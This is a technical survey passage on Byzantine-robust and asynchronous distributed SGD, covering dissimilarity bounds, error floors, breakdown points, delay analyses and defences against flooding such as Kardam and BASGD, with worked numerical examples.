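In the first situation the honest gradients have a spread of $(5 \times 3^2 + 15 \times 1^2)/20 = 3$ at every $x$. Many theorems assume that the spread never exceeds some constant $G^2$, which must be the same for every model $x$. This assumption fails for least squares, one of the simplest learning problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest workers, each holding a single data point. The first worker's loss is $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ and its gradient is $x$. The second worker's input is zero, so its prediction error does not depend on $x$ and its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is $x/2$ and the spread is $x^2/4$, which exceeds any constant once $x$ is large enough.

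The remedy is to let the permitted spread grow with the overall gradient. Honest workers satisfy $(G, B)$-bounded dissimilarity if, for every $x$,

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

In the least-squares example the spread equals the squared average gradient exactly, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ suffice.

At a minimum of $f$ the average gradient is zero, so $G^2$ must be at least the spread of the honest gradients at that point. If one model minimises every honest worker's loss, as can happen when it has enough parameters to fit all the data, $G$ can be zero even though the workers' losses differ. $B$ measures how much more steeply some workers' losses rise than others'.

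Allouah and colleagues derive values of $G$ and $B$ that suffice whenever each honest loss is convex with a smoothness constant of at most $L_{\max}$, and the average loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\mu$. In that case, $G^2$ can be twice the average squared honest gradient at the minimum, and $B^2$ can be $2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$. Smaller values may also hold, but this $B$ grows with $L_{\max}/\mu$, and a ratio of 100 gives $B^2 = 199$.

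### The error floor

With exact gradients, a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ makes a squared error of at most $\kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Substituting this into the convergence inequality and moving the second term to the left side gives, for $\gamma = 1/L$ and $\kappa B^2 < 1$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\,(f(x_0) - f^*)}{(1 - \kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

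The first term is the floor. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, as in the running example, the lowest $\kappa$ any rule can have is $1/3$. With that $\kappa$, $G^2 = 0.3$ and $B^2 = 1$, the floor is $0.1/(2/3) = 0.15$, and the second term is only 0.0006 after 10,000 rounds. At $B^2 = 2$ the floor doubles to 0.3. At $B^2 = 2.9$ it is 3, not far below the limit of 4 that holds for the untrained model, and at $B^2 = 3$ there is no guarantee.

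Ruan and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form. They construct two honest workers with one-dimensional losses of different curvature, and a rule that always shifts the honest average in the same direction by the maximum error allowed under $\kappa$. Gradient descent with this rule exactly minimises a slightly different function, so it settles away from the true minimum. With the numbers above, it settles at a squared gradient of 0.1, compared with the upper bound of 0.15.

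Their rule is artificial, since it uses knowledge of who is honest to do harm. It proves that nobody can derive a much better floor from $\kappa$, $G$ and $B$ alone, but a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may do better than its coefficient suggests. Allouah and colleagues give a weaker limit that applies to every algorithm. By the two-situation argument, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

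$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{b}{n - (2 + B^2)\,b}\,G^2 .$$

This is 0.0375 in the running example, a quarter of the floor for the best possible rule. For the 25 workers with minima at 0 and 4, where $G^2 = 3$ and $B = 0$, it equals the 0.25 found above.

### The breakdown point

The denominator in the last formula reaches zero when $b/n = 1/(2 + B^2)$. Allouah and colleagues prove that at or above this fraction no algorithm can guarantee any finite error. The breakdown point is the usual one half when $B = 0$ and falls to one third when $B^2 = 1$. With 25 workers, $B^2 = 1$ therefore allows at most 8 Byzantine workers, and tolerating 5 requires $B^2$ below 3.

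Suppose 5 of the 20 honest workers have gradient $g$ and the other 15 have gradient zero. The average is $g/4$ and the spread is $3g^2/16$, which is 3 times the squared average. So $B^2 = 3$ allows the whole gradient to come from 5 honest workers, the same number as may be lying.

For an example at this limit, suppose 5 workers have the loss $2(x - 10)^2$, 15 have the almost flat loss $x^2/1000$, and 5 have $2x^2$. Either group of 5 may be Byzantine. The average honest loss has its minimum near 10 if the last group is Byzantine and at 0 if the first group is. Both cases satisfy the dissimilarity condition with $G^2 = 0.3$ and $B^2 = 3$. Now replace the first two losses by $2(x - 100)^2$ and $x^2/100{,}000$. The same $G$ and $B$ still suffice, but the two minima are about 100 apart. They can be arbitrarily far apart if the middle group's loss is flat enough.

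For a given rule, the floor formula requires $B^2 < 1/\kappa$. This is stricter than the breakdown condition whenever $\kappa$ exceeds its lowest possible value. With the coefficients that *Fixing by Mixing* proves, the largest permitted $B^2$ for 25 workers is as follows.

| Byzantine workers | Limit for any algorithm | Trimmed mean | Krum variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
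| 8 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With 5 Byzantine workers and $B^2 = 1$, neither rule meets the condition. The floor of 0.15 therefore describes an ideal rule, and an operator who uses the trimmed mean cannot claim it.

Experiments also show training failing when well under half of the workers are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 10 honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and between 1 and 9 Byzantine workers that sent reversed gradients. They combined nearest neighbour mixing with each of four aggregation rules, and training failed with all four once more than about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to $B^2 = 2$. The result is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm the formula, since a rule may also fail because its $\kappa$ is too large.

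### Why momentum leaves this floor in place

With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its own past gradients. Averaging removes most of the random noise but not the difference caused by the workers' data, which has the same sign every round. In the example with minima at 0 and 4, the two groups' gradients always differ by 4. If each worker keeps 90% of its old average and adds 10% of the new gradient, starting from zero, the averages differ by 0.4 after one round and by almost 4 after 50. The messages are also still identical in the two situations, so the impossibility argument still holds.

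In the running example with $\sigma^2 = 4$, noise would add about $\kappa\sigma^2/(1 - \kappa B^2) = 2$ to the floor of 0.15 from the data. Momentum removes this addition, except for a term that shrinks with the step size. Ruan and colleagues prove that the remaining floor is of order $\kappa G^2/(1 - \kappa B^2)$ (one displayed formula in their discussion swaps $G$ and $B$, but the theorem has them in the right places).

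The word "order" hides large constants. The full version of their theorem requires $\kappa B^2 < 1/56$ and gives a floor of

$$\frac{21\,\kappa G^2}{3/8 - 21\,\kappa B^2}.$$

With $\kappa = 1/3$, $B^2$ must be below about 0.054, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with $B^2 = 1$. Even with $B = 0$ and $G^2 = 0.3$, the floor is 5.6, which is above the starting value of 4. According to the paper, a constant step size relaxes the condition to 1/28. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove a momentum bound for $B = 0$ with a floor of $36\kappa G^2$, which is 3.6 for the same $\kappa$ and $G^2$.

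### Mixing the vectors before aggregation

If the spread of the honest vectors causes the error, the server can try to reduce that spread before applying a robust rule. One method is bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in a 2022 paper on heterogeneous datasets. The server randomly divides the received vectors into small groups, averages each group, and passes the averages to the rule. An average of two honest vectors usually lies closer to the overall honest average than either vector does.

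One Byzantine vector contaminates its whole bucket. With buckets of two, 25 vectors become 13 averages, of which 5 may be contaminated, so the Byzantine fraction can rise from 20% to 38%. With buckets of three, there are 9 averages, and the contaminated ones may be a majority. The reduction in spread also holds only on average over the random groupings. An unlucky draw can put similar workers together, which leaves the spread almost unchanged even though the Byzantine fraction has risen.

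Nearest neighbour mixing averages each vector with the ones closest to it, so it involves no random draw. It helps most when few workers are faulty. With 10 faulty workers out of 1,000, the proved coefficient of the coordinate-wise median falls from 4.1 to 0.41, so the permitted $B^2$ rises from about 0.24 to 2.4. With 5 faulty workers out of 25, the proved coefficient gets worse, as calculated earlier.

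Mixing cannot lower $\kappa$ below $b/(n - 2b)$, because mixing followed by an aggregation rule is itself an aggregation rule. In the example with two situations, the server receives 20 gradients equal to 0 and 5 equal to $-4$ at $x = 0$. Each 0 is averaged with the other 19 zeros and stays at 0. Each $-4$ is averaged with the other four and with 15 zeros, and becomes $-1$. This shrinks the gap from 4 to 1, but 0 and $-1$ are the true gradients in the two situations, and the server still cannot tell which is correct.

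*Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, compared bucketing with nearest neighbour mixing in experiments with 17 workers. Krum's lowest accuracy across five attacks was 10% alone, 36% with bucketing and 70% with nearest neighbour mixing. For the geometric median, bucketing reduced the lowest accuracy from 58% to 40%, while nearest neighbour mixing raised it to 75%. Plain averaging reached 98% without any attack. Under one of the five attacks, nearest neighbour mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%.

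### Tests with 17 workers under different data splits

Ruan and colleagues' 2026 experiments used the same numbers of workers and separated the effect of uneven data from that of noise. They divided MNIST among the workers in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the split is. Workers hold very different digits when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and similar data when it is 10. They controlled noise by computing each gradient from either 1 or 64 images. The model was a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. They tested four robust rules, with and without momentum, against a baseline that averages only the honest workers' vectors.

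The first two tests involved no attack. With uneven data and 64 images per gradient, momentum made almost no difference, and every rule stayed visibly behind the baseline. With similar data and one image per gradient, training without momentum did much worse than the baseline, while training with momentum came close to it. The theory predicts both results.

No robust rule can eliminate such a gap. In the earlier example, where 20 workers send 0 and 5 send 1, the rule must return 0. If all 25 are honest, the right answer is 0.2. The squared error is then a quarter of the spread, or in general $b/(n - b)$ times the spread. Ruan and colleagues cite this lower limit from earlier work. For 17 workers with $b = 4$, the factor is 4/13, or about 0.31.

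They added 4 Byzantine workers only after that, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and one image per gradient. The Byzantine workers reversed their gradients, trained on altered labels, or sent the honest average shifted by a multiple of the honest vectors' standard deviation. Momentum reduced the training loss and raised the accuracy in every case, but a gap to the baseline remained. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, $\alpha = 0.5$ and 4 images per gradient. The paper gives these results as curves, without a table of accuracies, so the gap is hard to compare with a bound. All the tests with Byzantine workers on a given dataset used the same data split, so they do not show how the damage from an attack grows as the data become more uneven.

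### Estimating G and B

An operator needs values for $G$ and $B$ to use any of these formulas. Allouah and colleagues estimate them heuristically for their MNIST example. They train a model without Byzantine workers, choose a second model very far away, with every parameter equal to 10,000, and place 101 evenly spaced points on the line between the two. At each point they compute the spread of the honest gradients and the squared average gradient. For each of 100 trial values of $B^2$, they find the smallest $G^2$ that satisfies the condition at all 101 points, then keep the pair that gives the lowest error bound. This bound was far lower than the one with a constant $G$ alone.

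Every step of this procedure requires knowing which workers are honest, and an operator who knew that could average their vectors without a robust rule. If the server computes the spread from the vectors it receives, the attacker influences the estimate. In the example with minima at 0 and 4, the 20 vectors that agree have a spread of 0, while the 5 unusual vectors and 15 of the others have a spread of 3. Either group could be the honest one, so the messages are consistent with both $G^2 = 0$ and $G^2 = 3$.

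The server could compute the spread of every group of 20 workers and take the largest. The honest group is one of them, so this gives a valid upper limit for the current model, but a single Byzantine worker can make it arbitrarily large by sending a distant vector. Measuring the coefficient $\kappa$, instead of using a proved value, also requires knowing which workers are honest. When Allouah and colleagues compared their bound with real training losses on a least-squares problem, they set $\kappa$ to the largest ratio of squared error to honest spread that they observed under four attacks. A different attack could produce a larger ratio.

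An operator can avoid this circularity only by using information from outside the run. One way is to run a trial on trusted machines and data, provided the data resemble what the real workers hold. The trial measures the spread only at the models it reaches, and an attack may lead the real run to different models, so the trial's estimates of $G$ and $B$ may be too low. If the operator owns all the data, a better option is to shuffle them before dividing them among the workers, which makes the workers' losses nearly the same.

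## Checking delay when every worker is honest

The bounds so far assume that the server waits for every worker before it updates the model. If one of 25 workers takes ten times as long as the rest, the other 24 are idle for 90% of each round. Asynchronous training removes this wait. When a worker sends a gradient, the server applies it immediately and sends back the new model, and the worker starts on its next gradient. Meanwhile, the other workers are still computing gradients of older versions of the model.

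The delay $\tau$ of a gradient is the number of model updates between the version a worker used to compute it and the version to which the server applies it. In the formulas for centred clipping, $\tau$ was a length. If all 25 workers are equally fast, 24 other gradients arrive while a worker computes its own, so every delay is 24. If all workers are also honest and draw from the same data, the late gradients are genuine, but the workers computed them on earlier versions of the model.

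### The error from an old gradient

Leaving noise aside, the server uses $\nabla f(x_{t-\tau})$ where it should use $\nabla f(x_t)$. Smoothness limits the difference to $L$ times the distance that the model has moved:

$$\|e_t\| = \|\nabla f(x_{t-\tau}) - \nabla f(x_t)\| \le L\,\|x_t - x_{t-\tau}\|.$$

The model has taken $\tau$ steps in the meantime, each of the form $-\gamma u_j$. The squared length of a sum of $\tau$ vectors is at most $\tau$ times the sum of their squared lengths, so

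$$\|e_t\|^2 \le L^2\gamma^2\,\tau\sum_{j=t-\tau}^{t-1}\|u_j\|^2 .$$

If no delay exceeds $\tau$, each $u_j$ appears in at most $\tau$ of these sums. The average squared error over the whole run is therefore at most $L^2\gamma^2\tau^2 M$, where $M$ is the average of $\|u_j\|^2$.

With $L = 1$, $M = 25$ and $\tau = 20$, this limit is 1.0 at $\gamma = 0.01$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.001$. A step size ten times smaller reduces the error a hundredfold, so delay among honest workers does not create an error floor. However, a smaller step size requires a longer run. In the running example, the first term of the convergence bound is $4/(\gamma T)$. At $\gamma = 0.001$, this term is 0.4 after 10,000 updates and 0.004 after a million.

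### Conditions of a bounded-delay theorem

If the delay has any finite limit, a bounded-delay theorem guarantees that a small enough step size and enough updates make the average squared gradient as small as desired. The derivation above relies on every late vector being a true gradient of a recent model. An attacker's vector need not get closer to the current gradient as the step size shrinks. The limit on delay also assumes that workers are honest, because a malicious worker could make everyone else's gradients late by flooding the server with updates.

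A second condition concerns the noise. A worker draws its data sample when it starts computing a gradient, and the model changes several times before the gradient arrives. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) treats the sample as independent of every model version up to the one the server is about to update. This holds if the sample doesn't affect how long the computation takes. If some samples take longer than others, a gradient's arrival time gives information about its sample, and the noise in the gradients that arrive at a given moment may not average to zero.

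Theorems for more complicated algorithms need similar conditions. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm in which a second model, the critic, estimates future rewards. Its asynchronous result requires a delay-dependent limit on the critic's step size, a prescribed assignment of data batches, and sampling that does not anticipate later events. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the paper notes that violating them does not prove that training diverges.

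The check also requires a value for $M$. Many theorems assume bounded gradients, meaning that no honest stochastic gradient is longer than some fixed number. If that number is 5, $M$ is at most 25. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as common in analyses of asynchronous SGD. The assumption fails even for the loss $\frac{1}{2}x^2$, whose gradient grows without limit as $x$ does.

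The simple form of the convergence inequality drops the term $-\frac{\gamma}{2}(1 - \gamma L)\|u_t\|^2$. Keeping this term cancels the whole delay error when gradients are exact and $\gamma \le 1/(2L\tau)$. Delay then disappears from the bound and only limits the step size. For $\tau = 20$, the largest permitted step size is 0.025, which gives a bound of 0.016 after 10,000 updates, compared with 0.0004 for exact gradients without delay and $\gamma = 1$.

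Koloskova and colleagues use the same idea with noisy gradients. For $n$ workers that are always busy and a maximum delay $\tau_{\max}$, they prove that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(f(x_0) - f^*)}{\gamma T} + 4\gamma L\sigma^2 \qquad\text{for } \gamma \le \frac{1}{2L\sqrt{n\,\tau_{\max}}}.$$

A comparison with synchronous training should use the same number of gradients. Ten thousand synchronous rounds with 25 workers use 250,000 gradients, so the asynchronous server makes 250,000 updates. With $\sigma^2 = 4$, the best step size is 0.001 and the bound is 0.032. This is twice the synchronous bound of 0.016 because the constant in front of the noise term is larger. With a maximum delay of 24, the formula allows a step size of 0.02, but the noise already limits the best step size to 0.001. Delay therefore adds nothing to the bound until $\tau_{\max}$ reaches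 10,000.

### Maximum and average delay

Earlier theorems had $\tau_{\max}$ in place of $\sqrt{n\,\tau_{\max}}$, so a single very late gradient could make the guarantee useless. Koloskova and colleagues illustrate this with two workers, one fast and one that returns its only gradient at the end of training. Almost every update uses a fresh gradient, but the maximum delay equals the length of the run, so a bound based on it guarantees no progress however long the run lasts.

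The average delay describes this case better, and it is determined by the number of workers. When 25 workers are always busy, each server update makes the 24 gradients still in progress one update older. Over $T$ updates, the delays add up to about $24T$, so the average is about 24 however much the workers differ in speed.

This table gives the number of updates each analysis requires to bring the average squared gradient down to $\varepsilon$. The formulas omit constant factors, $L$ and the initial loss gap. The last column uses $\sigma^2 = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an average delay of 24, a maximum delay of 2,400 and, where needed, a maximum gradient length $g = 5$.

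| Analysis | Order of updates needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step size, older bound | $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2 + \tau_{\max}/\varepsilon$ | 280,000 |
| Constant step size, newer bound | $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2 + \sqrt{\tau_{\text{avg}}\tau_{\max}}/\varepsilon$ | 64,000 |
| Constant step size, bounded gradients | $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2 + \tau_{\text{avg}}\,g/\varepsilon^{3/2} + \tau_{\text{avg}}/\varepsilon$ | 162,400 |
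| Smaller steps for late gradients | $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2 + \tau_{\text{avg}}/\varepsilon$ | 42,400 |

The noise accounts for 40,000 updates in every row. The bounded-gradient analysis gives a result that does not depend on the maximum delay, but in this example it is worse than the newer general bound unless the maximum delay exceeds about 60,000.

The last row requires a change to the algorithm. Koloskova and colleagues use the normal step size for gradients with delays up to $2n$ and a step size below $1/(4L\tau)$ for those with longer delays. The smaller step size can be zero, which means dropping the gradient. Dropping helps because one very late gradient would otherwise force a small step size on all the others. Delays cannot be negative, so fewer than half of them can exceed twice their average. The server therefore keeps at least half of the gradients, and the maximum delay falls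 to $2n$. The method converges at the same rate per gradient as synchronous SGD, and no worker has to wait. In a test with 10 workers and a logistic regression model, dropping late gradients and shrinking them worked about equally well, and both handled occasional long delays better than a constant step size did.

*Ringmaster ASGD* (2025) makes the cutoff an explicit setting $R$. The server ignores any gradient with a delay of $R$ or more, and the worker starts again from the current model. A second version stops a computation once its delay reaches $R$, so workers waste less time. The paper claims the best possible guarantee for total computing time, even if the operator does not know in advance how fast each worker is.

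### Fast workers with different data

All of these results assume that the workers draw from the same data. If they don't, fast workers pull the model towards their own data. Suppose 5 of 25 honest workers have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-4)^2$ and the other 20 have $\frac{1}{2}x^2$. The average loss is smallest at $x = 0.8$. If the group of 20 is three times as fast, the server receives 60 gradients from that group for every 5 from the other. With small steps, the model settles where $60x + 5(x - 4) = 0$, at about $x = 0.31$. The squared gradient of the average loss there is 0.24, and smaller steps or a longer run would not reduce it.

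Dropping late gradients makes this worse. The slow workers' gradients have delays of at least 60, above the cutoff of $2n = 50$, so the server ignores all of them. The model settles at 0, where the squared gradient is 0.64. If the server gives each late gradient $n/\tau$ of its normal weight, the model settles near 0.13, where the squared gradient is about 0.45. Koloskova and colleagues warn of this bias and note that federated systems often have a similar one because they select more clients than they need and discard the slowest.

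One remedy is to choose the next worker uniformly at random, even if it is still busy, and let jobs queue at slow workers. Every worker then contributes equally in the long run, which removes the bias. But it also removes much of the speed gain, because the workers together can proceed no faster than the slowest one allows. Asynchronous training still saves time if workers are slow only occasionally.

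Delay can depend on the data even if all workers share one dataset. In reinforcement learning for language models, the training system computes gradients from the model's graded responses to prompts, and long responses finish late. *DORA* (2026) examined 365,120 responses from a system that limits delay to 3 updates. Responses one update late had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for those on time. Their pass rate was 55.6%, compared with 58.9%, but the gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. This indicates that responses to harder problems tend to arrive late, so a server that drops late responses would train less on hard problems. *DORA* concludes that bounded delay barely reduces quality, but the pass rates of late responses do not measure how late gradients affect the model.

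### Delay in the training of large models

Most of the recent tests at scale concern pipeline parallelism, which splits a model into consecutive stages and runs each on a different machine. In synchronous training, machines sometimes wait for other stages. Asynchronous schedules keep them busy but apply gradients late. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) used a schedule in which every gradient is exactly one update late, and compared each run with a synchronous run with the same settings. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (Jung, Shin and Lee, 2026) studied schedules in which the delay grows with the number of stages. For reinforcement learning, *GAC* (2026) varied the delay for GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

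| Training run | Delay in updates | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 360 million parameters | 1 | Validation loss 2.890 instead of 2.612 | Zmushko and colleagues |
| Muon, 360 million parameters | 1 | Validation loss 2.590 instead of 2.578 | Zmushko and colleagues |
| Muon, 10 billion parameters | 1 | Validation loss 1.911 instead of 1.906 | Zmushko and colleagues |
| Best earlier method, 95 million parameters, 32 stages | Up to 31 | 4.24 times as many steps to the same loss | Jung and colleagues |
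| GRPO | 16 | Substantially lower accuracy on reasoning tests | *GAC* |
| GRPO | 32 | Training collapses | *GAC* |

A delay of 1 in this table is comparable to the delay of 24 in the running example, because the error depends on the product $\gamma\tau$ and each update here uses a full batch of data and a full-sized step. Twenty-four single-worker updates, each with 1/25 of that step size, would move the model about as far as one update here.

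The optimizer matters at least as much as the length of the delay. A delay of one update severely damaged training with AdamW but did little harm with Muon, a newer optimizer. Zmushko and colleagues found that relying more heavily on past gradients consistently reduced the harm across optimizers, though they can't fully explain why. They also devised a correction that applies the newest available update twice and subtracts the previous one, to make up for the outdated update used in the step before. With this correction, the 10-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 1.906, the same as with synchronous training. When the delay varied between stages, their best configuration matched synchronous training with 4 stages, but its loss was more than 0.03 higher with 16.

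Jung and colleagues trace the problem to how Adam, the basis of AdamW, scales each parameter's update separately. If the directions in which the loss curves most steeply do not line up with individual parameters, the updates swing back and forth, and an old update may point the wrong way. Rotating the coordinates to match those directions cut the slowdown at 32 stages from 4.24 to 1.27.

None of this contradicts the theorems for SGD, which do not cover AdamW or Muon and hold only for smaller step sizes than the synchronous run uses. Jung and colleagues' bound for Adam contains the delay multiplied by the number of parameters, so it is of little use for predicting how much a particular large model will slow down. Zmushko and colleagues' result for Muon assumes star convexity, under which every stationary point is a global minimum. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption.

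In reinforcement learning, delay also affects the data, because an older version of the model generated the responses. Training systems compensate by weighting each response by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the older version was. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that long delays can make these weights very large, which increases the variance of the gradient. Capping the weights controls the variance but introduces a bias, through which the delay affects the convergence bound. The paper proposes a different way of capping, which outperformed standard GRPO variants and other asynchronous training methods in tests with fixed delays and in a simulated system where longer responses arrive later.

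## Checking delay when the attacker controls timing

The delay limits in these theorems are measured in model updates, and an asynchronous server updates the model for every vector it accepts. An attacker can therefore lengthen everyone else's delay by sending more vectors. A Byzantine worker doesn't have to compute anything, so it can send vectors as fast as its connection allows. Sending them so often that one worker dominates the server is called flooding.

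### One flooding worker can prevent convergence

*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) proves that a convergence theorem for this setting needs some restriction on timing. If honest workers' delays have no limit and the server may accept any number of successive updates from one worker, no distributed version of SGD can guarantee convergence, even with a single Byzantine worker.

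The proof relies on honest delays having no limit, which means the Byzantine worker may be faster than every honest worker for any length of time. During that time the server accepts only Byzantine updates, so the model moves only in directions the attacker chooses. Nothing forces this phase to end, so the gradient need not approach zero. Damaskinos and colleagues also sketch an argument that an algorithm without this weakness could solve asynchronous consensus, in which machines must agree on a value even though messages may take arbitrarily long. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that this is impossible if even one machine may fail.

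An attacker can move the model far from the minimum even with short vectors. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}x^2$, the model starts at $x = 2$ and the step size is 0.001. A Byzantine worker sends $-1$ every time, which is shorter than the true gradient of 2 at the start. If it sends 10,000 updates before the first honest gradient arrives, the model moves to $x = 12$, where the squared gradient is 144. With 25 workers, a step size of 0.001 is small enough for Koloskova and colleagues' theorem even at a delay of 10,000, but the theorem does not apply because the 10,000 vectors are not gradients of any recent model.

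Dropping late gradients, which helps when all workers are honest, makes flooding more effective. In this example, a server with 25 workers and a cutoff of 50 updates would discard every honest gradient and keep every Byzantine one, because the Byzantine gradients always arrive on time.

### Kardam's two filters

The same paper introduced Kardam, an algorithm that limits how often the server accepts updates from the same workers. An incoming gradient has to pass two filters.

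The Lipschitz filter relies on smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model should cause only a small change in the gradient. Each worker reports the distance between its last two gradients divided by the distance between the two models on which it computed them. When a new gradient arrives, the server computes a similar ratio from that gradient, the last accepted gradient and the last model update. It accepts the new gradient if this ratio is no larger than the $(n-b)$-th smallest reported ratio. With 25 workers and $b = 5$, the limit is the 20th smallest. Even if Byzantine workers lie about their ratios, this limit stays between the 15th smallest honest ratio and the largest honest ratio.

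The frequency filter prevents flooding. When a gradient arrives, the server lists its sender along with the senders of the last $2b$ accepted gradients. It rejects the gradient if any $b$ workers together account for more than $b$ of these $2b + 1$ entries. Since at most $b$ workers are Byzantine, at least $b + 1$ of any $2b + 1$ successive accepted gradients come from honest workers, or 6 out of 11 when $b = 5$.

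This rule forces the 11 entries to come from 11 different workers. If one worker appeared twice, that worker and any four others on the list would account for at least 6 entries, and the server would reject the update. If fewer than five workers were on the list, they would account for all 11 entries, and the server would again reject it. At least one of every 11 accepted updates must therefore come from outside the ten fastest workers, so Kardam gives up much of the speed that asynchronous training is meant to provide. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the filter is too harsh and note that it can lead to workers taking turns in a shuffled order.

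If all $b$ Byzantine workers stop responding, the server needs at least $2b + 1$ honest workers to keep updating the list, or $3b + 1$ workers in total. The theorem assumes slightly more, $n > 3b + 1$, which allows at most 7 Byzantine workers out of 25.

Kardam also gives late gradients less weight, for instance by multiplying a gradient that is $\tau$ updates late by $e^{-0.2\tau}$. Training diverged without such a factor in a simulation on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the average delay was 12 updates.

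Damaskinos and colleagues ran most of their tests without Byzantine behaviour. With 10 workers and $b = 3$, the filters discarded 19.6% or 27.9% of the gradients, depending on how the server weighted late ones. In the only attack they tested, 3 of the 10 workers sent $-10$ times their gradient, and Kardam rejected every Byzantine vector. This setup has one worker too few to meet the condition $n > 3b + 1$, which requires at least 11 when $b = 3$. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that resilience has to be proved mathematically because nobody can test all possible attacks.

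### The guarantee for Kardam

In the notation used here, the bound on the average expected squared gradient contains terms that shrink as training continues, plus

$$\sigma^2 + 2LR\sigma + L^2R^2 = (\sigma + LR)^2 .$$

The convergence theorem does not define $R$, which appears to be the radius of the region in which the model eventually stays. In the running example, with $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, this remainder is 4 even if $R = 0$, and 9 if $R = 1$. The squared gradient is at most 4 before training starts, so the theorem does not guarantee any progress. Smoothness alone can give a better bound, because if the centre of the region is a stationary point, the squared gradient is at most $L^2R^2$ everywhere inside it, whatever the algorithm does.

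The paper also claims that the gradient converges to zero with probability one. The argument shows that accepted updates point in roughly the right direction on average, but only while the true gradient is longer than $\sigma$. This requirement resembles Krum's condition on the noise, but with a much smaller factor multiplying $\sigma$. In the running example, the gradient has length at most 2 at the start, so the condition fails from the first update.

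The proofs in the supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* raise a further doubt because they appear to leave out a bias caused by delay, although the theorem is supposed to hold for unlimited delay. One step concerns an honest gradient that the server accepted a few updates ago. It sets the gradient's expected value equal to the true gradient at the model the server had when it accepted the gradient. But the paper assumes only that an honest gradient is unbiased at the older model on which the worker computed it. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}x^2$, a worker that computes its gradient at $x = 10$ sends 10 on average, even if the server's model has since reached 0, where the true gradient is 0.

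Another step limits the change between successive accepted gradients to $L$ times the distance the model moved. However, the filter enforces only a limit derived from the ratios of gradient change to model movement that workers report, and noise inflates those ratios. In the running example, noise typically makes two honest gradients differ by about 2.8. With a step size of 0.001, the model typically moves no more than about 0.07 in 25 updates, so an honest worker would report a ratio of around 40 or more, although $L$ is 1.

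Later tests of Kardam were also unfavourable. *BASGD* (Yang and Li, 2021) cites a finding by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta that Kardam, under attack, discards most correct gradients to remove all the faulty ones. This may be because the server divides by the length of a single update, while workers divide by the distance covered over many updates, so noise inflates the server's ratio more. Otsuka and colleagues (2026) tested Kardam on MNIST without any attack. At its best step size, it reached an average accuracy of 70.3%, while every other method they tested reached at least 98.7%.

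### Buffers and trusted data

Yang and Li's method, BASGD, lets workers run asynchronously but makes the server update the model less often. The server assigns each worker to one of $B$ buffers. When a worker sends a gradient, the server adds it to the average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends back the latest model. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server combines the $B$ averages with a robust rule such as the coordinate-wise median, updates the model and empties the buffers.

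Yang and Li suggest $2b + 1$ buffers for the median. For $b = 5$ this means 11 buffers, each with two or three of the 25 workers. The Byzantine workers can corrupt at most 5 buffers. A Byzantine worker that sends a thousand vectors can outweigh the honest workers in its own buffer, but the median still counts that buffer only once. The server also can't update the model until the uncorrupted buffers, at least 6 of them, have received honest gradients. Flooding therefore cannot increase the number of updates, which limits the delays of honest workers.

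BASGD slows training. Otsuka and colleagues compared methods on a least-squares problem with 40 honest workers and a limit of 32,000 gradients. They gave BASGD 10 buffers and replaced its robust rule with a plain average. Near the end of training, BASGD's loss averaged 0.0089 above the minimum, compared with 0.0035 for synchronous SGD and 0.00014 for ordinary asynchronous SGD.

In Zeno++ (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020), the server uses trusted training data to score each gradient as it arrives, so it doesn't need to collect gradients from several workers before judging one. Yang and Li object that storing data at the server can be a privacy or legal risk in federated learning, and Otsuka and colleagues add that it may make distributed training less efficient. Also, because the server scores each gradient individually, an attacker who finds slightly biased vectors that pass could still flood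 the server with them unless it separately limits each worker's contributions.

### Counting updates instead of workers

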